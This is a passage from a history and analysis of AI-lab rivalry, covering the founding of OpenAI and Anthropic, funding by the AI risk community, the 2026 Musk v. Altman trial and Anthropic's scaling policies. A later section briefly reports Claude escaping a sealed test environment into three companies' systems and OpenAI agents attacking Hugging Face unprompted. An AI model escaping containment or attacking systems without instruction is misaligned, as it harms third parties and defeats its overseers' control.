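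Torres argues that without the summit DeepMind might not have got off the ground, or at least not when it did. The summit very likely did affect the timing. It is less certain that DeepMind would never have started without it, because Hassabis had wanted to do this for seventeen years and money was about to become easier to raise. Hinton's paper came out in the autumn of 2012, and by the end of that year Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind. If Hassabis had failed to find money in 2010, he could have tried again two or three years later, when companies were paying tens of millions of dollars for three researchers.

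By then he might have joined Google as an employee, with no company to sell and so no way to set conditions. The community's help therefore probably got DeepMind started a few years earlier and gave its founders enough bargaining power to ask for safety terms. Those terms achieved little, while DeepMind's early start gave Musk and Altman a rival to fear in 2015.

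## Why did fear of one lab lead to the founding of OpenAI?

OpenAI's founders started it in response to DeepMind and its owner, Google. They feared that a single company would build AGI first and control it, and they concluded that they should build it before that company did. Many of their private emails, which became public through Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, show this reasoning. Both sides chose messages that helped them, so the selection isn't neutral. But the founders wrote the emails years before the lawsuit, which makes the emails better evidence of their reasons than what they later said in court.

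### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He suggested that many of the fifty or so best researchers might join, that a non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and that the staff would earn start-up rewards if it worked. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the court file.

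By 24 June Altman had a fuller plan. The lab would create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". Five people would govern the lab and decide, in doubtful cases, what was good for the world. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. He also proposed delaying a public letter he was planning about regulation until the lab was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all." He had therefore already agreed to back a rival to DeepMind when he hosted its ethics board seven weeks later.

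Altman's argument skips several steps. Even if nobody could stop AI, people might have slowed it, and most of those who worried about safety wanted more time. His own plan casts some doubt on how inevitable AI was. If about fifty people could decide who built AGI, the field was small enough that an agreement among them and their employers might have delayed AGI by a few years. He also said nothing about how Google would respond to a new competitor.

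An example shows why that matters. Suppose that Google, left alone, has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, either by losing control of its AI or by using it to dominate everyone else. A more careful newcomer would run a 20% risk and has a 30% chance of finishing first. It therefore lowers the overall risk by 0.3 × 20, or 6 percentage points. But competition makes both labs hurry. If the hurry adds more than 6 points to the danger, whoever wins, the newcomer has made the world less safe, even though its founders were right about Google and right about themselves. In general, a newcomer helps only if

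q × (g − s) > r,

where q is its chance of winning, g is the risk if Google wins, s is the risk if the newcomer wins, and r is the danger that the competition adds. A newcomer could also do some good without winning, by pushing its rivals towards better habits. In the published emails of 2015, Altman and Musk worry about g and never mention r.

### A rival from the first day

Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped to avoid a contest. In November 2015 he told Musk that he wanted OpenAI to enter the field as "a neutral group" and to shift the conversation towards humanity winning, whichever company did the work. Musk liked the draft announcement but thought $100 million in funding would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Brockman to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the other donors didn't.

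OpenAI launched on 11 December. That morning Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone on the team "massive counteroffers" the next day, and he asked to raise their pay. The day after the launch, OpenAI added $100,000 to the founding team's offers of $175,000 each. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because its philosophy was "one mind to rule the world". He warned that without the best people, OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind".

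In the same month he told his colleagues that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This is a bad rule in a race that neither side wants, though it may be a good one in the car business. A competitor who always assumes that the other is further ahead will never think it is safe to slow down.

The best-known early objection was to OpenAI's openness. Altman and Musk said they would spread AI widely so nobody could monopolise it. Days after the launch, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, argued that this made sense only if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. Many people would then have AIs of about equal strength, and the main question would be who controlled them. But if AI made the sudden leap that Bostrom feared, which researchers call a hard takeoff, publishing how to build it would put it in the hands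 of the most careless person willing to use it.

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is missing from the released copy sent Musk the essay and warned that his approach might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, answered that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer, and Musk replied "Yup." Sutskever wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing was still the right strategy at that point, partly because it helped with recruitment.

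Sutskever had a sensible answer to Alexander, but it removed much of the difference between OpenAI and Google. Because OpenAI planned to keep its most powerful work to itself, it had to rely on its structure and its founders' characters to show that it was safer than Google. In 2017 the founders fell out over OpenAI's structure and each other's characters.

### The quarrel over control

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI needed far more money. In emails that OpenAI (2024) released to answer Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever wrote that its hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year, although AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware in total. He wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Nine days later Musk forwarded a New York Times article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote,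 and he thought this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed, and the founders again responded to a rival by planning to build on a larger scale. He proposed that OpenAI remain a non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company with its own hardware in 2018, and at some unknown date become a government project.

Musk asked for most of the shares in the new company, the post of chief executive and control at the start. He said his control would "change quickly" as the board grew to perhaps sixteen people, leaving him about a quarter of the influence. On 20 September Sutskever replied for himself and Brockman. He wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, but they said Musk's terms gave Musk himself a path to absolute control. They also asked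 Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive and whether AGI was really his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of making money in two or three years had kept them from raising the question of control earlier. Musk ended the talks nine minutes after the email arrived and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

The founders were now making the same argument against each other that they had made against Google. A serious weakness of this argument is that anyone who trusts himself more than the people running the existing labs can use it to justify starting another, as Musk did with xAI in 2023. The fear of Hassabis was also poorly supported. None of the published emails contains evidence that he wanted to rule anyone, and he had turned down more money from Facebook to get safety terms from Google. The founders had better reason to worry about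 Google itself, which owned his lab and could ignore those terms.

In January 2018 Musk declared that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, emailed him privately that if OpenAI couldn't compete but kept publishing its research, it "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy each advance and apply it on a larger scale. Musk forwarded the email and called it exactly right. Neither man suggested that OpenAI should stop, and both wanted to attach it to Tesla, which could pay for a larger effort.

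Brockman answered Musk the same night with a long note on OpenAI's future. He called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool. He thought OpenAI should try its best to remain a non-profit and put more effort into safety to keep that moral high ground, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". OpenAI wanted to build safe AGI but was not willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

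This is the published emails' clearest recognition of the danger of racing, and it is part of a plea to a donor who was about to leave. In the same note, Brockman proposed custom chips, a massive data centre and growth from about 40 staff at the start of 2017 to 900 at the end of 2020. He believed only OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. He didn't say how its leaders would recognise a down-to-the-wire race or what they would do in one.

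Musk left the board in February 2018. A little over a year later, OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money. In the draft announcement, OpenAI addressed the problem that Brockman had left open by promising to merge with another organisation that shared its values if this would avoid a race that squeezed out safety. According to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, the trial confirmed that OpenAI discussed a merger with Anthropic during Altman's brief removal in November 2023. The two labs have remained competitors.

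In December 2018, before the for-profit arm existed, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google, without a dramatic change, at "0%. Not 1%." That estimate makes q zero in the formula above, so OpenAI could only add to the danger unless it improved its rivals' behaviour. Musk was badly wrong about its chances, but by his own estimate, the lab he had founded to restrain Google had so far failed to do so.

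### What the 2026 trial added

The trial opened in Oakland on 28 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity by turning OpenAI into a money-making business. OpenAI's lawyers said the company had never promised to remain a non-profit forever and that Musk was suing a competitor.

Musk told the jury that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk placed this conversation in 2015. The New York Times history dates it to about July of that year, after Altman had proposed the lab and Musk had agreed to the plan. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates it to 2013, which would fit Musk's account better. The insult may well have hardened Musk's distrust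 of Google, but if it came in July 2015 it can't have been the origin of OpenAI.

Altman gave a similar motive in broader terms. He testified that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). He was explaining why he objected to Musk's demands in 2017, but his statement also matches what he wrote about Google in 2015.

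A less generous explanation is that the founders wanted power and money for themselves. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that nobody could really believe love of humanity was driving any of this. "It's power," he said. Jurors learned that Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Money is a poor explanation for the founding, though, because in 2015 OpenAI was a non-profit and its recruits were turning down larger offers. Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. By 2017 money had become an influence, as Sutskever and Brockman admitted. The desire for power is harder to rule out at any stage, since a person who fears Google controlling AGI and a person who wants to control it himself would both propose building it first.

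The verdict did not decide between these accounts. On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding and dismissed his claims. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Since he sued in 2024, the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk said he had not understood the full extent of the change until 2023. He promised to appeal and complained, correctly, that the court had never judged the merits.

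Even a ruling on the merits would not have settled whether starting another AGI lab was wise. The court had to consider whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed a promise about its structure, and neither side had any interest in arguing that starting the lab was unwise.

### The community's support

The AI risk community supplied much of the fear behind OpenAI. Musk and Altman had both read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and met him. But Bostrom had also co-written the 2013 model in which extra competitors make a race more dangerous, and the founders' emails contain no sign that they took up that idea. The community's writers can reasonably say that Musk and Altman took up only their warning about AI itself.

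The AI risk community's institutions gave more direct support. In January 2015 Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. *Timeline of AI safety* puts OpenAI's founding in the same year as the conference in Puerto Rico and the open letter on AI that brought the institute to wider notice. Musk later gave OpenAI $38 million, nearly four times as much. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute's work with Aguirre and others, wrote favourably about OpenAI in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). The institute's website also carried a less favourable piece, Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open*.

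The largest support came from Open Philanthropy, which in March 2017 recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years. According to *OpenAI General Support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a general grant and a partnership. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected this influence to be the main benefit of the grant.

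Open Philanthropy reasoned that AGI might arrive within twenty years, and that a lab at the front of the field would then matter far more than any group that only studied the risks. It thought that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted this description. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on spreading AI widely, citing Alexander's essay, but OpenAI had since moved closer to its view. When its grant to OpenAI ended, Open Philanthropy would ask whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk, or was becoming one with Open Philanthropy's help.

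Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties help explain why Karnofsky expected people at OpenAI to listen to him, but they also made it harder for him to judge the lab from outside.

The more serious fault in Open Philanthropy's write-up is that it did not discuss whether the $30 million might speed up AI or intensify OpenAI's rivalry with DeepMind. A funder trying to reduce the danger from AI should at least estimate that risk, and the community had been writing about AI races for years.

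### Hoffman and Yudkowsky

Within weeks of the grant's publication, the blogger Ben Hoffman noticed the omission and argued, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, that people who feared AI had spent their money on the thing most likely to make the problem worse. If OpenAI and DeepMind were doing research that led towards superintelligence, he reasoned, then OpenAI had taken away DeepMind's comfortable lead, and with it the time to check its work. Each lab might also rush because it feared the other would. If their research did not lead towards superintelligence, OpenAI was still drawing money, talent and Karnofsky's time away from the institutes that worked on the real problem. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four such institutes combined.

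Hoffman thought the second possibility more likely. OpenAI's later language models made the first look much more important, so his argument about the race has held up better than his view of where OpenAI was heading. He also wrote that he had found nobody in the community willing to defend the founders' original idea of OpenAI as their own opinion.

Readers replied that the field had never been a contest between two labs. Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had large research groups before OpenAI existed. One reader argued that DeepMind had done far more to start a race when AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which brought a surge of interest and investment in Asia. Another thought that people would take AI safety more seriously if they heard about it from a lab that was also good at building AI.

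The presence of other labs makes OpenAI one competitor among several and weakens the idea that DeepMind had a secure lead to lose. But Microsoft and Baidu were not organised around reaching AGI first, and emails that came out later show that OpenAI's founders saw themselves in a contest with DeepMind from the week they launched. The emails support Hoffman's account of OpenAI's motives. They provide much less evidence about the other half of his claim, that DeepMind became less careful. Altman's report of the counteroffers suggests only that DeepMind fought for staff.

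Eliezer Yudkowsky was harsher, writing on Twitter in 2021 that nothing else Musk had done could make up for the damage that OpenAI's launch did to humanity's chances of survival. He thought a spirit of cooperation had begun to form, and that Musk destroyed it by turning the question into one of who should have the technology. The 2015 conference and Musk's seat on DeepMind's ethics board are some evidence of that early cooperation. It is doubtful that it would have lasted, since Google and Baidu had already bid against each other for Geoffrey Hinton's team, and Google and Facebook for DeepMind. There is better evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that the question changed. In the published emails, the founders write far more about who should control AGI than about how anyone could make it safe.

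### The funders' reply

Moskovitz later rejected the idea that Open Philanthropy had helped to bring OpenAI into existence. After going through old messages and talking to Karnofsky, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm sooner, and that other donors might have given more. He hoped the grant had slowed things down, but claimed only that it had not sped them up.

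Moskovitz is right that the grant did not create OpenAI, which was more than a year old by then. But critics can still ask whether the grant helped the lab grow. One participant in the discussion compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where a rare ball is a breakthrough and each draw costs money, so more money buys more draws. Moskovitz answered that OpenAI only needed to raise another $30 million, at any valuation, and that its original backers had promised up to $1 billion.

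That promise was weaker than it sounds, because it rested largely on Musk's private assurance that he would cover any shortfall, and six months after Open Philanthropy's grant he threatened to stop his funding. The $30 million grant was also equal to nearly four-fifths of everything Musk gave. It probably did make OpenAI more secure during a bad year, although other investors were keen and could probably have filled the gap.

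There is also some evidence for the slowing effect. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the other founders, reported that Altman had told her Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give much more if OpenAI remained a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million. This is a second-hand account of a tentative offer, but it suggests that the board seat gave Karnofsky a say in the most important decision OpenAI faced that year. OpenAI remained a non-profit for another eighteen months, but the quarrel with Musk would probably have delayed the change anyway, and Karnofsky was still on the board when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019.

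Karnofsky later defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and called this bad. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have existed in its place. He called the claim that OpenAI had harmed the world "highly debatable" and said much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

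Outsiders can't easily check what Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board achieved. One forum participant remembered an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the seat had led to good changes she couldn't describe because of confidentiality agreements. In 2017, Open Philanthropy set itself a fair test, which was to look for "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but the public still has very little evidence to judge whether it was met.

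Karnofsky gave up the seat after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped found Anthropic, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board. In November 2023 she and other directors dismissed Altman, but he returned within days, and Toner and a fellow director, Tasha McCauley, left the board. Although some in the community think the mistake was losing the seat rather than buying it, a single seat could never have guaranteed control of the board, and by 2023 the staff and investors OpenAI had needed to compete with Google had more power over its future than the directors did.

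## Did Anthropic ease the race or add to it?

Anthropic did both. It has persuaded other companies to adopt some safety practices, and it has become one of the two strongest competitors in the race. Its founders intended from the start to spread those practices, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now admits that Anthropic's success also speeds up the field. Most disagreement about the company is over which effect is larger.

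### Leaving OpenAI

Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research and led the work on its language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. His sister Daniela was its vice-president of safety and policy. They left around the end of 2020, and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined their new company, Anthropic, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021).

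The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, reports that Dario Amodei and others complained to board members about Sam Altman. They said he had already decided the terms of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft and the release of GPT-3 while letting objectors think they had a say. They believed that running an AGI company this way could end in catastrophe. Hao thinks the split was also about power, and that Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed.

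The Amodeis had better grounds for distrust than OpenAI's founders had in 2015, because they had worked under the man they distrusted. But the group that left also felt it had to hurry. Their own research had shown that each generation of models would need far more computing power, so the cost of competing would keep rising. One of them told Hao that if they wanted to do something, "we're on a clock". So they rushed to start a company that could compete with OpenAI, which they thought was moving too carelessly.

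### The early money

The AI risk community paid for Anthropic's first two years. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Jaan Tallinn had led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grant-maker, also invested. Anthropic did not publish how much each investor paid. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX and then a leading donor to effective altruism, led the second round. Anthropic listed Tallinn and two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, among the other investors.

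Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO* gives the size of these rounds and several later ones:

| Year | Raised | Led by | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | $461 million |
| 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | $3 billion |
| 2023 | $450 million | Spark Capital | $4.5 billion |
| Late 2025 | $13 billion | Iconiq | $183 billion |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer and others | $965 billion |

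Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Bankman-Fried's firm Alameda Research invested about $500 million in Anthropic, which would be roughly 70% of the first $704 million the company raised. It puts the stake at nearly 14%, while other reports give 8%, perhaps because later investors had diluted it. FTX's administrators sold the stake for about $1.3 billion in 2024 to repay the exchange's creditors.

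The money from Tallinn and Bankman-Fried mattered more than the community's help to DeepMind or OpenAI. No venture-capital firm led a funding round for Anthropic until 2023, when one partner at Spark Capital pressed for the investment while other firms were more interested in OpenAI. The people behind GPT-3 could probably have found ordinary investors earlier, but they would have had to raise a very large sum before ChatGPT had shown that such models could make money. Without that money, Anthropic would probably have started smaller or given up more control to its investors.

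Tallinn had already seen Google buy DeepMind and DeepMind's safety terms lose their force. Anthropic's founders designed their company to avoid the same outcome. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must by law balance profit against the public benefit of developing AI responsibly. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect most of its directors. The founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. So no buyer can take control as Google did, and the early investors have little control either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees can jointly overrule the trust, which he thinks looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Its trustees have chosen directors such as Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings for their experience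 of building companies. Tallinn's second investment therefore went to a better-structured company than his first, but the structure's value as a safeguard still depends mainly on the founders' judgement.

### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) sets out the reasoning behind the company most fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He thinks the danger of AI depends on how carefully people train and test their models, and on whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong, rather than being a fixed chance of disaster like a roll of the dice. Someone therefore has to learn how to do this well, and he argues that the best place to learn is a company with powerful models. If that company also succeeds commercially, it shows that developers can afford to be careful. Others can copy its published methods, and will want to match its practices because they compete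 with it for staff, customers and good publicity.

Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He says the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

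The formula for OpenAI credits a newcomer's caution only if it wins. Amodei's theory adds a benefit when it loses. Suppose its example lowers the danger from each rival by d. It then makes the world safer if

q × (g − s) + (1 − q) × d > r,

where q is again the newcomer's chance of winning, g and s are the risks from an unimproved rival and from the newcomer, and r is the danger that competition adds. With the earlier figures, winning contributes 6 percentage points. If copying lowers each rival's risk by 5 points, the 70% chance that a rival wins contributes another 3.5. The newcomer now helps as long as the competition adds less than 9.5 points.

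Nobody has measured d or r, so these figures only show what the argument needs. But Amodei concedes that d and r rise together. He writes that a leading company can pull others upwards with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", and that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if a company can set good examples from second place, it doesn't need to be first, and that its attempts to be first push its rivals to hurry. He also thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate for superintelligence, which would make d small.

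### Does safety research need the strongest models?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that the pause Tallinn and others called for in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. In his view, the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone, so studying them for such dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine" of insight.

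This supports the claim that some safety research needs strong models. But if the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous AI, Anthropic's first years produced less such research than its founders had hoped. Amodei could answer that Anthropic needed those years to reach the frontier before the research became useful. That is plausible, but it justifies those years only as preparation for later work, and the company was adding to the competition the whole time.

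Researchers can study a lab's models without owning the lab. Amodei now wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. If the labs had offered this access in 2021, the case for founding another lab would have been weaker. They didn't, and a company that grants outsiders access can also withdraw it. The need for access that can't be withdrawn is the best argument for a safety-minded lab, but it would apply equally to one that stayed a little behind the leaders.

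Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, makes a different objection. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes him accusing Anthropic of "tractability washing", meaning that a company that worries publicly about AI but builds it anyway makes the problem look solvable, and so makes building AI seem acceptable for anyone. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and was debating him, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on the problem, but said it would be better if nobody were progressing towards superintelligence. Miles's position seems more reasonable, since Anthropic can be better than its rivals without giving anyone a reason to want more labs.

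### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Many in the AI risk community supported Anthropic because they believed it would stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. The clearest public basis for this belief is *Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published in March 2023. It said the company generally did not publish its work on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said that Anthropic had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic was now releasing Claude because the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

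Anthropic made a sacrifice when it delayed releasing Claude. It had trained the model months before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and became famous for it. The delay is evidence against the view that Anthropic only ever wanted to win.

A month after the statement, TechCrunch reported on a document Anthropic was showing investors. The company planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day. People who had heard the founders talk about restraint were dismayed, partly because they learned of the plan from a journalist. In 2023 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could read about 75,000 words at once, far more than ChatGPT could. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, became a favourite with programmers, and in October 2024 Anthropic was the first major lab to release an AI that could operate a web browser.

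Critics say that Anthropic broke its word. Some recall being led to expect that it would not release models much more capable than its competitors', and would compete on safety and reliability instead. Defenders can reply that in its 2023 statement Anthropic promised only to be thoughtful about demonstrating new abilities, and even one of its harsher critics accepts that none of these releases was a major advance on the best existing models. The evidence for a stronger promise is people's memories of conversations, and founders seeking support had an incentive to let people believe they had made one. It seems that Anthropic did not break a public commitment but did abandon an aim that had won it much of its support.

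By 2026 Anthropic was defending its lead but still sometimes gave up part of it. It held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and Amodei later said Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by doing so, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Holding back a release protects the public from a model but does less to slow the race, because the company can still use the model to build the next one.

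### Setting a rule, then loosening it

The best evidence for the race to the top is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The company defined levels of dangerous ability, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and set the safeguards that each level required. It said it would pause if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who had worked with Amodei at OpenAI and was a trustee of Anthropic, argued that responsible scaling policies made protective measures urgent and a pause more likely. He also thought they made regulation more likely, and wrote that he would have significant reservations if he believed they made it less likely. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the name was misleading because it implied that a company clearly could keep scaling responsibly. Siméon Campos, another critic within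 AI safety, thought Anthropic's policy lacked basic parts of ordinary risk management and gave too rosy a picture.

Other labs soon adopted something similar. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write similar frameworks. Meta and xAI published theirs in early 2025.

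Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, but it does not deserve all the credit. Researchers outside the company, including Christiano, had helped develop the idea, and the British government had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Public pressure after ChatGPT would probably have led every large lab to adopt some policy anyway. Anthropic probably influenced the form of these policies, with thresholds written down in advance, and perhaps brought them about a year or so sooner.

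Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, adopted in February 2026, requires the company to publish safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models. But it drops the promise to pause whenever safeguards are inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

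There is a case for the change, because if one careful lab stops and the others carry on, the most careless of them may reach superintelligence first. The new rule resembles the 2013 race model, in which the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. But the original promise mattered most when Anthropic had the most to lose by stopping, and under the new rule a company in a close race doesn't have to stop. The change also weakens Amodei's wider theory. If rivals copy Anthropic's good practices, they can also copy its retreat from them, and each can now say that it will pause when it is far enough ahead.

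### What Anthropic has become

Anthropic had about 40 employees at the time of its second funding round. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and another $16.8 billion in the following three months, according to Mowshowitz. Its coding product, Claude Code, helped it overtake OpenAI for the first time early in the year. The planned share price valued the company at more than $1.3 trillion, and trading began on 19 November. Business Today estimated that the first investors' $124 million would be worth about $36 billion.

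Anthropic has also promised to spend $475 billion on computing power over the next decade, most of which it can't cancel, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Mowshowitz counts about $800 billion. One agreement, with Musk's company SpaceXAI, could cost up to $120.5 billion. To pay these bills, Anthropic needs better models to sell, whatever its founders believe.

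Anthropic also plans to pursue the most dangerous part of the race itself. Mowshowitz reads its share filing as resting on "closing the loop", which means getting AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. In September, Amodei had written that this process must "be pursued very carefully, if at all". The two statements can both be sincere, since a company that fears a technology still has strong reason to build it if it expects to be ruined without it.

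In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, says Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that the technology's abilities could outpace its safety. Few other companies would have admitted this, as Anthropic's defenders would point out, and it counts in favour of the company's honesty, but the investors' money still funds the race.

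### "We must slow the pace"

In August 2026 Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Claude had broken out of a supposedly sealed test environment and entered the systems of three real companies. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to.

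Amodei gave that attack as one of his two reasons for *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the building of AI. He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, a plan he linked to an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It has three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits independent evaluators, who work inside it with access like an employee's and report on its safety.
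2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was letting evaluators observe its work. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's essay as saying that Anthropic would slow down alongside others, and that American companies together should slow by no more than their lead over China. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) compared Amodei with Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned in protest at the danger. It found that they agreed about the problem, but that Anthropic was offering to do only one thing by itself, which was to let others watch what it did.

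Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would adopt the evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. OpenAI's pledge is still the quickest example of a rival matching Anthropic, though OpenAI's own circumstances may have contributed as much as Anthropic's example. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, and the company badly needed to restore trust after the attack.

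President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so without government help, AI companies may be unable to legally agree on a pace. The plan's most important steps therefore depended on people who did not want them.

Sceptics doubted Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked why anyone should let the industry regulate itself. A year earlier David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had accused the company of using fear to win rules that would suit it. Albergotti, a longtime technology reporter, thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere. Sacks's accusation is hard to reconcile with a plan that invites outsiders in to publish unfavourable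 findings. Karpf's point holds even if Amodei is sincere, because limiting every company's speed would help to preserve their current ranking. But Anthropic's position in the months around the essay was weaker than Karpf suggests, and Mowshowitz thinks it had lost ground to OpenAI that summer.

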